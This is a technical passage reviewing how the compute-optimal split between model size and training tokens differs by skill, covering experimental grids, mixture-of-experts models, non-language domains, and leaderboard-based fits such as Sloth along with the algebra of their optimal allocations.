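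The main weakness of these experiments is that they all used the smallest budget. Repeating them at every budget would have taken well over 1,000 further models, too many for the researchers to train. The claim that knowledge is more parameter-heavy than code at equal shares is therefore based only on models trained with 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, a budget for which the original Chinchilla rule gives only about 220 million parameters. The researchers also acknowledge that they had few knowledge benchmarks that were large, free of reasoning and low enough in noise to use with small models. They used code to represent reasoning because it is easier to define, so other kinds of reasoning may behave differently.

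### The validation set changes the loss optimum

The loss optimum also depends on the mix of text a developer puts in the validation set. The validation set behind the Llama 3 trend is not public, so Roberts and colleagues built three of their own, each with 20,000 samples. They drew the samples from FineWeb (web pages), FineWeb-Edu (FineWeb's educational subset) and The Stack (code).

As the share of code in the training text increased, loss on The Stack fell steadily and loss on both web collections rose steadily. None of the three had its lowest loss at an intermediate mixture, as a set that represented both skills might. FineWeb is a common source of general text, but its loss closely followed loss on the knowledge datasets.

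On the original training mixture, the best N differed by over 30% between validation sets at the smallest budget, and by over 10% at each of the three largest. For some of the other mixtures, the difference at the smallest budget was almost 50%. The best model was larger when measured on the two web collections than on The Stack.

Because of these differences, whether a skill counts as parameter-heavy or token-heavy can depend on the validation set. A skill whose optimum lies between those of FineWeb and The Stack is token-heavy by one validation set and parameter-heavy by the other. A developer can avoid this ambiguity by reporting the best N and D for the skill itself and, when comparing them with a loss optimum, stating which text was used to measure the loss.

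The fall from 30% to 10% suggests that the choice of validation set matters less for large models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that isoFLOP curves become flatter as the budget grows, which would also make a wrong choice of N matter less. Roberts and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that accuracy curves might not flatten in the same way, because small models are often on the flat bottom part of the S-shaped curve that links loss to accuracy, while larger ones have reached its steep part.

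### Mixture-of-experts models and free parameters

The models in the grids above used every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some of its layers with many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Adding experts raises the total number of parameters but leaves the compute per token almost unchanged, so the developer can add parameters without training on fewer tokens.

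Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, used this approach to study recall and reasoning. They trained models with 8 to 256 experts per layer, with each token using between 2 and 16 of them, and also varied the width of the layers. All the main runs used the same 125 billion tokens, mostly web text, mathematics and scientific writing, so the ratio of tokens to total parameters changed only with the number of parameters.

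Scores on TriviaQA and HellaSwag, which the researchers class as memorisation, kept improving as they added parameters and the ratio of tokens to total parameters fell. Scores on two sets of school mathematics problems, GSM8K and GSM-Plus, were best near 20 tokens per total parameter and got worse at higher and lower ratios. With 125 billion tokens, the best ratio means about 6 billion parameters.

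Beyond the peak, validation loss continued to fall while answer loss on the mathematics problems rose. A developer who chose the number of experts by validation loss would have kept adding them and made the model worse at mathematics.

The researchers checked several other explanations. Removing GSM8K's training problems and the synthetic problems derived from them lowered the scores but left the trend in place. Taking each model's most common answer from 128 attempts raised the scores, as did reinforcement learning on mathematics problems after training, but neither removed the decline. The trend did change somewhat when they combined reinforcement learning with the removal of the GSM8K data. In a separate set of models trained mainly on Python, results on two programming benchmarks were similar to those on the mathematics ones.

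At the same ratio of tokens to total parameters, models that used more experts per token were better at reasoning. The best design also depended on compute. When few parameters were active for each token, adding experts helped with mathematics too, and hurt it only in models with more active parameters.

Nakamura and colleagues present this result as consistent with the one for knowledge and code, but it does not confirm that result, because the experiments test different things. In an ordinary grid, a skill is parameter-heavy only if extra parameters help it more than the tokens they displace would. Here they displaced none, so any benefit to recall was enough, which is a much weaker condition. The finding for mathematics is more surprising, because extra parameters did harm even though they displaced no tokens.

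One additional run varied the tokens instead. The researchers trained a model with 16 experts per layer on 1 trillion tokens and compared it with the same design trained on 125 billion:

| Benchmark | 125 billion tokens | 1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 27.9% | 53.5% |
| HellaSwag | 42.6% | 53.8% |
| GSM8K | 31.8% | 36.3% |
| GSM-Plus | 18.8% | 21.4% |

Recall gained far more from the extra tokens than reasoning did, the opposite of what the labels "parameter-heavy" and "token-heavy" would suggest. The researchers attribute this to the extra text being mostly general web pages, since good mathematical text was scarce. That is plausible, but it means the run changed the mixture as well as the number of tokens. The researchers also expect the best number of experts for reasoning to be higher with more training text, so the peak near 20, found with a corpus of 125 billion tokens,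 may not carry over to a larger one.

### Games, images and particle jets

Outside language, three groups have scored a single grid by both its training objective and a task.

In *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games*, Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues (2023) trained models to predict an expert player's moves. For their main example, the complex dungeon game NetHack, they trained models of ten sizes, from 200,000 to 200 million parameters. They measured performance by the average score over at least 500 games.

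In *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict images one pixel at a time. They trained seven models at each of five compute budgets, up to 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, on images of 32 by 32 pixels. They measured how well a simple classifier could recognise objects from the models' internal activations, and how closely the models' completions of half-hidden images resembled real images.

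In *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation*, Amram, Faroughy and colleagues (2026) studied models that generate jets particle by particle. Jets are the sprays of particles that come out of high-energy collisions. The task measure compares real and generated jets on five physical quantities, including mass and the number of particles.

The table gives the exponent a, which describes how fast the best N grows with the budget.

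| Grid and fitting method | a from loss | a from the task |
|---|---|---|
| NetHack, a parabola per budget (Tuyls and colleagues) | 0.61 | 0.51 (game score) |
| NetHack, one surface for all runs (Tuyls and colleagues) | 0.590 | 0.605 (game score) |
| Images, a parabola per budget (Yan and colleagues) | 0.55 | 0.56 (classification) |
| Images, a parabola per budget (Yan and colleagues) | 0.55 | 0.49 (completion) |
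| Jets, a parabola per budget (Amram and colleagues) | 0.92 | 0.92 (physical quantities) |

For jets, loss and the physical measure gave the same exponent and mostly the same best size at each budget. This is the closest agreement in the table, but it is weak evidence that the two measures share an optimum. The five budgets spanned only a factor of ten, the exponent has an uncertainty of 0.18, and the isoFLOP curves were so flat that the smaller models did hardly worse than the best ones. Amram and colleagues estimate that even the smallest model in their main series had learned 98.4% of what there was to learn. When model size makes so little difference, the two optima could differ without the difference showing up in the results.

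*PLUM* (2025), a study of models that recommend items to users, also found that the best model size rose with the compute budget, whether models were judged by training loss or by the share of relevant items among their top ten suggestions. The largest model, with 3 billion parameters, was never the best, having trained on less than half as many examples as the next largest.

The NetHack results depend on the fitting method. When a parabola is fitted for each budget, the best model size for game score grows more slowly with compute than the best size for loss, although the 95% confidence intervals for the growth exponents overlap (0.43 to 0.59 for score and 0.52 to 0.71 for loss). When one curved surface is fitted to all the runs, with a term for the product of log N and log D, the best size for score grows slightly faster than the best size for loss. Tuyls and colleagues recommend testing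 both methods on runs left out of the fit and keeping the more accurate one.

The best model size depends heavily on whether the target is loss or game score. The researchers used the parabolas to calculate the best size for 40 billion training samples, each a single move in the game. It was 138 million parameters for loss and 32 million for game score, or 290 and 1,250 samples per parameter. To save compute, they trained each model size once, at a constant learning rate, and used snapshots from those runs in place of shorter runs. They accept that this makes the exact exponents uncertain.

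The image models show the clearest difference between tasks. The optimum for classification grew almost exactly like the optimum for loss, but completion favoured more data. Yan and colleagues suggest that recognising an object requires abstract concepts, which a model can learn from a moderate number of images, while drawing one also requires textures and rare details.

They say the data for completion must grow three to five times faster than the data for classification, but their exponents show a much smaller difference in growth. Ten times the compute calls for 3.2 times as much data for completion and 2.8 times as much for classification. The factor of three to five better describes the gap between the projected amounts of data. At 10²⁴ FLOPs, they project 16.4 billion images for completion and 4.1 billion for classification at the same image size, but that budget is four orders of magnitude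 larger than those of most of their runs.

The forecasts were accurate closer to the grid. For each task, the researchers trained one model at the predicted optimum, using five times the largest budget in the grid. Classification accuracy was 46.41% against a forecast of 46.39%, and the distance between completed and real images, where lower is better, was 240 against a forecast of 244. These runs confirm the predicted scores but not the predicted split, because the researchers didn't also train larger and smaller models at the same budget.

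Yan and colleagues repeated the grid with images of 16 by 16 and 64 by 64 pixels. Their projections imply that the best model size for classification grows as C^0.46 at the lowest resolution and C^0.66 at the highest. This difference is larger than the one between classification and completion at 32 by 32 pixels, so for these models image resolution affected the exponent more than the task did.

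## Fitting a skill to the scores of published models

Many developers, and nearly all outside forecasters, cannot afford a grid of training runs. A cheaper method requires no training and instead fits a formula relating the existing benchmark scores of published models to each model's N and D. Sloth, which Maia Polo and colleagues published at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, is one such formula.

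The scores come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking for which the company Hugging Face tested every submitted model on the same questions. The first version used six benchmarks, and the second used six harder ones because models were starting to reach the ceiling on the originals. Maia Polo and colleagues collected scores for 30 model families. A family is a set of models of different sizes that share a developer, a training recipe and data sources, such as the Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Twenty-eight families had scores on the first version, 17 on the second and 15 on both.

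### From model size and tokens to a score

Sloth first computes a few latent skills for each model from its size and training tokens, and then computes benchmark scores from the skills. The formula for each skill is

skill = a + b₀ log N + b₁ log D + b₂ log N log D.

Each family has its own intercept a, which captures whatever the family's members have in common, such as the quality of their training text. The slopes b₀, b₁ and b₂ differ between skills but are the same for all families. The slope b₂ is the coefficient of the interaction term, which lets the benefit of more parameters depend on the number of tokens. Economists use the same formula to relate a firm's output to its inputs, with the intercept measuring how efficiently the firm uses them.

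If b₀ equals b₁ and b₂ is zero, the skill depends only on the product of N and D, and so only on the training budget. Laws that use total compute are therefore a special case of Sloth. With any other values, different splits of the same budget can produce different levels of the skill.

The second step turns the skills into a score on each benchmark:

score = γ + (1 − γ) σ(η), where η = offset + the sum of loading × skill.

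A loading measures how strongly a benchmark depends on a skill. As before, σ is the S-shaped curve and γ is the guessing score. Suppose a four-option test has an offset of −0.2 and loadings of 1.0 on one skill and 0.4 on another. A model with skill levels of 1.0 and 0.5 has η = −0.2 + 1.0 + 0.2 = 1.0. Since σ(1.0) is 0.73, the predicted score is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.73, or about 80%.

In the basic version, Maia Polo and colleagues set γ to the guessing rate for multiple-choice tests and to zero for most others. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models avoid false answers, has no obvious guessing rate, so they set γ to the score that only 1% of leaderboard models fell below. A more flexible version estimates γ and replaces the S-shaped curve with a small neural network whose output can only rise with its input. Both curves rise, so neither affects the ranking of allocations.

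Because the benchmarks share a few skills, there are fewer numbers to estimate. With 30 families and three skills, Sloth has 159, compared with 420 for a version with a separate formula for each of the 12 benchmarks. The researchers choose the numbers that bring predicted scores closest to actual ones, using a measure of error that limits the influence of outliers. The search can get stuck on a poor solution, so repeating it from several starting points helps. Each fit takes seconds on a laptop.

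### Loadings, rotation and the names of skills

The fit produces numbered skills without names, and many different sets of skills give exactly the same predicted scores. Suppose skill A is log N and skill B is log D. Replacing them with their sum and their difference, and adjusting the loadings to match, would change the best allocation for each skill without changing any prediction. On a fixed budget, skill A is highest with the largest possible model and skill B with the most tokens, while their sum, log N + log D, is the same for every split.

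Such a replacement is called a rotation. Maia Polo and colleagues proved that, for the basic version, the data determine the skills and loadings only up to a rotation. They chose one using a standard method that looks for many loadings close to zero, so that each benchmark depends mainly on one skill. They named the three skills based on which benchmarks had high loadings, and describe the names as subjective.

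| Benchmark | Content | Leaderboard version | Main skill in Sloth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | school mathematics | 1 | Reasoning |
| MMLU | exam questions in many subjects | 1 | Reasoning |
| ARC | school science | 1 | Knowledge |
| HellaSwag | completing everyday scenarios | 1 | Knowledge |
| Winogrande | working out what a pronoun refers to | 1 | Knowledge |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding false answers | 1 | not named |
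| MATH Level 5 | hard mathematics problems | 2 | Reasoning |
| MMLU-Pro | harder version of MMLU | 2 | Reasoning |
| GPQA | graduate-level science | 2 | Reasoning |
| BBH | puzzles in logic and language | 2 | Reasoning |
| MuSR | multi-step reasoning about stories | 2 | Reasoning |
| IFEval | following instructions that a program can check | 2 | Instruction following |

Sloth's skill names can be misleading. Its "Knowledge" skill is mostly common sense, while MMLU, parts of which Roberts and colleagues used to measure factual knowledge, falls under "Reasoning". The allocation for "Knowledge" may therefore not be the right one for a developer who wants a model that recalls facts.

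Some findings also depend on how many skills the researchers fitted. Three skills gave the best predictions on the combined leaderboards, and instruction following then depended on both model size and the number of tokens. That interpretation no longer held with four skills, and with two, instruction following merged with the other skills. But reasoning depended mostly on model size and only slightly on tokens, regardless of the number of skills.

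A developer can avoid the rotation problem by targeting a benchmark instead of a named skill. A benchmark's η is the same under every rotation, so the budget split that maximises it is also the same. This does not correct any errors in the slopes.

### Predicting the larger members of a family

Maia Polo and colleagues tested Sloth by predicting the scores of models they had left out of the fit. For each test family, they fitted the formula to the family's smallest model and to the other families, then predicted the scores of the family's larger models. If the test family consisted of base models, they also left out the instruction-tuned versions (those trained further to follow instructions), and vice versa. Sloth's average errors were similar to or lower than those of the version with a separate formula for each benchmark.

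Much of the accuracy seems to come from knowing the score of the smallest model. For Yi-1.5, 01.AI's model family, a law based on total compute with the same intercept for every family was off by 11.0 points on the first leaderboard. Giving each family its own intercept cut the error to 2.3 points, and Sloth with three skills cut it to 1.7. Sloth did worse than the compute law with family intercepts on DeepSeek-Coder, a family of programming models, with an error of 9.5 points compared with 6.9.

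The Yi-1.5 result also provides no test of the token slope b₁, because all the models in that family trained on the same number of tokens. Going from a smaller model to a larger one then changes the predicted skill by

(b₀ + b₂ log D) × (log N of the larger model − log N of the smaller one).

The slope b₁ cancels out, so Sloth could predict every larger model's scores perfectly and still have the wrong value for b₁. A developer needs that value to choose between parameters and tokens.

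### Random family effects and anchor benchmarks

*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025), written by a group that includes several of the Sloth researchers, keeps Sloth's formula for skills but estimates it differently. It expands the data to 285 models in 170 families, counting each fine-tuned version of a model as a separate family.

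The paper treats the family intercepts as random draws from a normal distribution with a mean of zero. In Sloth, each intercept is a free parameter, so a family with only one model doesn't help estimate the slopes, because its intercept can adjust to match any skill level. With random intercepts, the fit can use such a family by comparing it with others. This matters a lot because 113 of the 170 families in the paper's list contain a single model.

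Cai and colleagues settled the rotation by requiring each of four anchor benchmarks to depend on only one skill: MATH for mathematics, IFEval for instruction following, HellaSwag for common sense and BBH for logic and language. The other eight benchmarks can depend on all four skills. A statistical criterion that penalises extra complexity slightly favoured six skills, but three of the six were highly correlated, so the researchers used four. The anchors make the skills easier to interpret, but choosing them still requires judgement.

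Cai and colleagues also model each score with a beta distribution, which only takes values between 0 and 1 and, for a given precision, has less spread near either end. Sloth only minimises prediction errors, whereas this full probability model lets them derive standard errors for the slopes and prediction intervals for the scores of new models. When they held out the larger models in several families, nearly all the observed scores fell within the 95% intervals. The intervals were widest for GPQA and MuSR, where performance did not improve cleanly with model size.

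The estimated slopes are as follows, with standard errors in brackets.

| Skill (anchor benchmark) | log N | log D | log N × log D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH) | 0.432 (0.051) | 0.774 (0.086) | 0.026 (0.024) |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 0.190 (0.055) | 0.324 (0.088) | 0.154 (0.034) |
| Common sense (HellaSwag) | 0.840 (0.064) | 0.384 (0.076) | −0.039 (0.015) |
| Logic and language (BBH) | 0.656 (0.107) | 0.445 (0.154) | 0.010 (0.050) |

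Skill is measured in standard deviations of the family effects. The slopes reproduce the paper's published allocations if N is in billions of parameters, D is in trillions of tokens and the logarithms are natural. The first column therefore gives the effect of model size at 1 trillion tokens, and the second gives the effect of tokens at 1 billion parameters.

Taken at face value, the fit suggests that mathematics benefits more from extra tokens and common sense from extra parameters. For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens, doubling the tokens adds about 0.54 units of mathematics skill, while doubling the model size adds 0.30. For common sense, the gains are 0.27 from doubling the tokens and 0.58 from doubling the size.

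Cai and colleagues conclude that instruction following depends less on size and tokens than the other skills do, and suggest that this is because models acquire it largely after the main training run. But instruction following has a large interaction term, so the comparison depends on scale. At 10 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, its slopes are 0.54 for size and 0.68 for tokens, similar to those for the other skills.

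### Where the estimate of the token effect comes from

To see which data can determine the token slope, it helps to rearrange the formula for a skill:

skill = (a + b₁ log D) + (b₀ + b₂ log D) × log N.

If every model in a family trained on the same number of tokens, the first bracket is constant for that family. The scores show how large the constant is, but not how much of it comes from the intercept a and how much from tokens. For example, for a family trained on 2 trillion tokens, raising b₁ from 0.2 to 0.8 and lowering the intercept by 0.6 × log 2, or 0.42, leaves every prediction unchanged.

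With free intercepts, as in Sloth, only families whose members differ in token count can determine b₁. Without such families, b₁ would have no unique value, and one assumption behind the researchers' proof about rotations would fail.

The papers' lists of models do not include token counts, but they set an upper limit on the number of useful families. In the larger dataset, 57 families have more than one model. Seven of these are Llama 3, Yi-1.5 or fine-tuned versions of them, and Maia Polo and colleagues note that all the models in each of these two original families had the same token count. That leaves at most 50, many of which are fine-tuned versions of the same base models and so repeat the same token counts. Grouping them with their base models leaves fewer than 30 families that could contribute, and some of those probably also used a single token count.

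The estimates for the three named skills in Sloth use even less data, because Maia Polo and colleagues fitted them only to the 15 families on both leaderboards. At most 13 of these families can help to determine b₁. Even in families that vary their token counts, the effect of D can be hard to separate from other changes. If a developer trains the larger models on more tokens, N and D rise together, and later models may also have better training text.

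The interaction slope b₂ has a different weakness, which is that its estimate can reflect other differences between model families besides the amount of training text. It can be estimated by comparing families with different fixed token counts, because each family's scores rise with model size at a rate of b₀ + b₂ log D. Maia Polo and colleagues motivate the term by comparing Pythia and Qwen2 on two benchmarks. Pythia's scores barely rose with size, while those of Qwen2, which was trained on much more text, rose steeply. But the two families also differ in age, developer and text quality, any of which could explain why scores rose more steeply with size in Qwen2.

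### Newer models have more tokens and better recipes

With random intercepts, every family helps to determine b₁, because the fit can use the tendency of families with more training tokens to score higher. This is a valid solution to the shortage of useful families only if a family's intercept is unrelated to its N and D, which is hard to believe. Tokens per parameter grew by a factor of 3.1 a year by the Epoch AI estimate given earlier, while developers also improved their text filtering, architectures and post-training (the fine-tuning that follows the main run).

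By a rough calculation, this bias could account for a third of the estimated slope for mathematics. Suppose that better recipes raised a skill by 0.3 units a year with N and D unchanged, and that the number of training tokens for models of the same size grew 3.1-fold each year. A comparison between families would then add about 0.27 to the slope for log D, none of it caused by the extra tokens. The true bias could be smaller or larger, and it would be greatest for the skills that developers improved most by means other than raising N or D.

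If developers added better mathematical text while increasing D, this could explain part of the high token slope for MATH. In Sloth, by contrast, reasoning skill, which includes mathematics, depended mainly on model size. The two studies differ in their data, their definitions of the skills and their treatment of model families, so this disagreement does not show that release date is the cause.

Another check is to split log D into two variables, the family's average and each model's deviation from that average. The slope on the deviation would reflect only comparisons between models in the same family. If it were much lower than the slope on the average, differences in recipe would be a likely explanation. There may be too little data to estimate the slopes precisely.

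Post-training creates a similar problem. Maia Polo and colleagues found that instruction tuning changed instruction following much more than differences in model size or training tokens did. Giving the tuned models their own intercept removes any effect of tuning that is the same at every size. But if a developer tunes its largest model more carefully than the others, the extra improvement inflates the estimated benefit of parameters.

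Fine-tuned models also make the dataset look larger than it is. Nearly 50 of the 170 families are versions of Llama 3. They inherit its training text and token count, so they add little evidence about the effect of tokens beyond what Llama 3 provides. The fit treats their intercepts as independent, which probably makes the standard errors for the token slopes too small. Cai and colleagues say that their families are a working grouping, not a random sample of families, and that their reported uncertainty is conditional on the fitted model.

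The skills are also estimated from partly different sets of models. HellaSwag was on the first leaderboard, while MATH, IFEval and BBH were on the second, and only 98 of the 285 models appeared on both. Cai and colleagues assume that, given a model's skills, whether a score is missing does not depend on what it would have been. They acknowledge that the results could be biased if this is wrong.

### The same slopes for every family

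Both methods assume that an extra token or parameter moves every model family by the same amount on the skill scale. The intercept then cancels when a developer compares two splits of a budget, so the recommended split is the same for every recipe. But Roberts and colleagues found that adding text relevant to a skill moved its best allocation towards larger models. A family trained mostly on code should therefore have different slopes for programming from one trained mostly on web pages.

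Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) address the assumption more directly in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*. They trained over 2,000 models on 23 versions of a training dataset to study how removing duplicates, filtering text and rewriting it with a language model alter scaling. If such choices change how quickly performance improves with N and D, a different intercept for each family cannot account for their effects.

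Cai and colleagues accept that models from different families can respond differently to size and data, and suggest letting the slopes vary between families in future work. They also suggest adding the data mixture and training procedure as inputs. Either change would require more families with several models each, because one model is not enough to estimate a family's slope.

### Cost and credibility compared with a grid

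Fitting a skill to leaderboard scores takes almost no compute, whereas the nine-budget grid described earlier would use about 5.5 × 10²² FLOPs. The leaderboard data also include much larger models, with up to 180 billion parameters, compared with 8 billion for the largest in the grid of Roberts and colleagues. Large models can score well above chance on hard tests such as MATH Level 5, where the small models in a grid may get almost nothing right.

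A grid of training runs is still better evidence for choosing an allocation. Its designer varies N and D while keeping the training text and recipe fixed, so a difference between two models with the same budget comes from the split between N and D, apart from noise and imperfect tuning. The developers of leaderboard models chose N and D together with everything else. Cai and colleagues are right to describe their slopes mostly as associations, but choosing an allocation requires knowing what would happen if one developer changed only N and D.

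Leaderboard fits are more convincing as forecasts of the next model in an existing family, because the family's smallest model gives the intercept and the developer's recipe may not change much. Maia Polo and colleagues say Sloth's main limitation is that it needs at least one model from the family. They also warn that its flexible version may extrapolate poorly to models very different from those in the data.

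A developer could combine the two approaches by training a few models with its own recipe and adding them to the leaderboard data as a new family. Without noise, four models, covering two sizes and two token counts, would be enough to solve for that family's intercept and three slopes. In practice, the developer would need more runs to average out the noise, and the models would have to be large enough to score above chance on the target benchmark.

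## Solving for the best model size and token count under the budget

A fit predicts a skill for any model size N and token count D, and the compute budget C requires that 6ND = C. At the best pair, a 1% increase in N and a 1% increase in D would improve the skill equally. Videau and colleagues derive this rule for validation loss, but it applies to any smooth fit unless the best pair lies at a limit on N or D. If increasing N helped more, the developer could increase N by 1%, cut D by about 1%, and get a better model for the same compute.

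### The fit with an interaction term

The fit to leaderboard scores from the previous section was

skill = a + b₀ log N + b₁ log D + b₂ log N log D.

Write u for log N, v for log D and ℓ for log(C/6), with natural logarithms throughout. The budget then requires u + v = ℓ. Replacing v with ℓ − u leaves one unknown:

skill = (a + b₁ℓ) + (b₀ − b₁ + b₂ℓ) u − b₂u².

This is a parabola in u. If b₂ is positive, it opens downwards, and its highest point (the vertex) is at

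u\* = ℓ/2 + (b₀ − b₁)/(2b₂).

The best log D is then ℓ − u\*. If b₂ is negative, the parabola opens upwards and the vertex is the worst split, so the best split is at whichever end of the allowed range is further from the vertex. If b₂ is zero, the parabola becomes a straight line and the best split is again at an end, unless b₀ equals b₁, in which case all splits are equally good.

The family intercept a appears only in the first bracket, which doesn't contain u. A family with better training text therefore has a higher parabola, with its peak in the same place. This is why Maia Polo and colleagues report one optimal allocation for each skill, which applies to all families.

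The same algebra works for a benchmark that depends on several skills. Its predicted score rises with a weighted sum of the skills, and a weighted sum of these formulas has the same form. The developer multiplies each skill's b₀, b₁ and b₂ by the benchmark's loading on that skill, sums each coefficient across the skills, and uses the totals to find the vertex.

### Why tokens per parameter come out constant

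The published derivations stop at the vertex, but one more step shows how much the formula has already decided. Subtracting the best log D from the best log N gives

log N\* − log D\* = (b₀ − b₁)/b₂, so N\*/D\* = exp((b₀ − b₁)/b₂).

The budget has disappeared. Calling this ratio r, the best allocation is

N\* = √(r × C/6) and D\* = √(C/(6r)).

With 100 times the compute, both the model and the amount of training text should be ten times larger for any skill whose optimum is inside the allowed range. The best number of tokens per parameter can differ between skills, but for each skill it stays the same as the budget grows.

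Using 1% more parameters adds 0.01 × (b₀ + b₂ log D) to the skill, and using 1% more tokens adds 0.01 × (b₁ + b₂ log N). Setting these gains equal gives a condition that involves N and D only through log N − log D.

The interaction fit makes the best N grow as C^0.5 whatever the leaderboard data, so its agreement with the Chinchilla rule isn't independent support for that rule. Kaplan's group had found that the best N grows as C^0.73. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) used the Chinchilla formula to simulate runs for the small models that Kaplan's group had used, left the embedding parameters (which represent individual tokens) out of the count, and got an exponent close to 0.73. Growth rates can therefore depend on the range of model sizes and on what counts as a parameter. The interaction fit can't represent this dependence, or the finding by Roberts and colleagues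 that the gap between the knowledge optimum and the loss optimum was largest at small budgets.

Adding squared terms would remove the restriction. The translog formula from economics, on which this fit is based, normally includes them. With extra terms c₀(log N)² and c₁(log D)², the best N grows as C raised to the power

(b₂ − 2c₁) / (2(b₂ − c₀ − c₁)),

provided that b₂ is greater than c₀ + c₁. The exponent is one half only when c₀ equals c₁. The cost is two more slopes per skill, from data that barely determine the existing three.

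### Instruction following as an example

Cai and colleagues estimated b₀ = 0.190, b₁ = 0.324 and b₂ = 0.154 for instruction following, measured by IFEval. The ratio is

r = exp((0.190 − 0.324)/0.154) = exp(−0.870) = 0.419.

The best model has 0.419 billion parameters for every trillion training tokens, or about 2,400 tokens per parameter. That is around 120 times the Chinchilla ratio.

For a budget of 1.6 × 10²² FLOPs, N × D must be 2.67 × 10²¹, which is 2.67 in billions times trillions. The best N is √(0.419 × 2.67) = 1.06 billion, and the best D is 2.67/1.06 = 2.52 trillion. These are exactly the published values, and the other budgets match almost as well:

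| Budget (FLOPs) | N and D from the formula | Published N and D |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 × 10²⁰ | 0.13 billion, 0.32 trillion | 0.13 billion, 0.32 trillion |
| 4.0 × 10²¹ | 0.53 billion, 1.26 trillion | 0.53 billion, 1.27 trillion |
| 1.6 × 10²² | 1.06 billion, 2.52 trillion | 1.06 billion, 2.52 trillion |
| 2.5 × 10²³ | 4.22 billion, 10.07 trillion | 4.22 billion, 10.06 trillion |

Six of the ten published allocations for IFEval have this ratio, and the other four are at a limit on model size (N) or token count (D). Maia Polo and colleagues list two instruction-following allocations that are not at a limit: 0.30 billion parameters with 3.24 trillion tokens, and 0.72 billion parameters with 7.78 trillion tokens. Both have about 10,800 tokens per parameter.

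The other three skills that Cai and colleagues study have no usable vertex. For common sense, b₂ is negative. For mathematics and for logic and language, b₂ is positive but so small that the vertex falls at an absurd ratio, about 500 million tokens per parameter for mathematics and over a million parameters per token for logic and language. The limits on N and D, covered in the next section, therefore determine all the published allocations for these three skills.

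### Units matter when there is an interaction

The match depends on measuring N in billions and D in trillions because of the interaction term. Measuring D in billions instead would add a constant to log D, and the interaction term multiplies that constant by b₂ log N, which changes the slope on log N. Without an interaction term, the intercept would absorb the constant and the units wouldn't matter.

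To use the IFEval fit with model size measured in single parameters and data in single tokens, b₀ must change to 0.190 − 0.154 × log(10¹²) = −4.07 and b₁ to 0.324 − 0.154 × log(10⁹) = −2.87, while b₂ stays the same. The negative slopes describe the effect of size for a model trained on one token and the effect of tokens for a model with one parameter. The change of units does not affect the recommended allocation.

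Applying the published slopes with N and D both in billions would give 2.4 tokens per parameter, a thousand times too few. Using base-10 logarithms would give about 7,400 tokens per parameter. Anyone publishing such slopes should state the units and the logarithm base.

The formula also has a weakness, because the benefit of extra parameters, b₀ + b₂ log D, becomes negative when D is small enough. For IFEval this happens below 0.29 trillion tokens, where the fit predicts that a larger model follows instructions worse. It also predicts that more training text harms performance below 0.12 billion parameters. Both thresholds are inside the range Cai and colleagues allow, which starts at 0.15 trillion tokens and 0.07 billion parameters. These effects are more likely to come from using one product term for the whole range than from the models themselves.

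### An additive law allows different growth rates

A developer with a grid of training runs can instead fit the Chinchilla formula to the skill's own answer loss:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Write K for C/6 and replace D with K/N:

L = E + A N^(−α) + B K^(−β) N^β.

The second term falls as N grows and the third rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives αA/N^α = βB/D^β, which is the equal-gains rule again. Solving for N and D,

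N\* = G × K^(β/(α+β)) and D\* = K^(α/(α+β)) / G, where G = (αA/(βB))^(1/(α+β)).

Positive constants always give exactly one minimum. At that minimum, the size penalty divided by the data penalty equals β/α. This ratio is 1.05 with the corrected Chinchilla constants, which matches the penalties of 0.182 and 0.173 in the 7-billion-parameter row of the first section's table.

The optimal number of tokens per parameter scales as C^((α−β)/(α+β)), so it stays constant only if α equals β. If α is smaller than β, the size penalty falls more slowly with parameters than the data penalty does with tokens, so the optimal split puts more of each budget increase into parameters.

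This example uses two invented skills, with N and D both in billions. Skill X has A = 0.6, B = 1, α = 0.2 and β = 0.3. Skill Y has A = 0.53, B = 1, α = 0.3 and β = 0.2.

| Budget (FLOPs) | Best N and D for X | Tokens per parameter, X | Best N and D for Y | Tokens per parameter, Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10²¹ | 10 billion, 99 billion | 10 | 10 billion, 100 billion | 10 |
| 6 × 10²² | 40 billion, 249 billion | 6 | 25 billion, 397 billion | 16 |
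| 6 × 10²³ | 160 billion, 625 billion | 4 | 63 billion, 1,582 billion | 25 |

At the smallest budget, the same model is best for both skills. With 100 times the compute, the best model for X is two and a half times the size of the best for Y. An interaction fit could match both skills at one budget but would then keep the ratio at 10 at every other budget.

Fitted growth rates vary, and some are extreme. In *Unveiling Scaling Behaviors in Molecular Language Models*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained models on molecules written in five text notations and fitted an additive law to each. Their exponents imply that the best N grows as C^0.86 for one notation and C^0.97 for another, so nearly all extra compute should go into parameters. I would not rely on these figures, because α was only 0.017 to 0.059. At α = 0.017, making a model ten times larger lowers the size penalty by only 4%, so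 that term is hard to distinguish from the constant E.

The freedom to differ only helps if the law fits, which it did not on the skill datasets of Roberts and colleagues.

### Coupled and saturating forms

Two laws from 2026 change the additive formula, and both papers test them on loss, not on benchmark skills. The Skaling law of Videau and colleagues raises the sum of the two penalties to a power:

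L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k.

Since k is positive, the loss is lowest wherever the sum in the brackets is lowest, so the formulas for N\* and D\* stay the same. The recommended model size and token count still change, because fitting the new form to the same runs gives different values of A, B, α and β.

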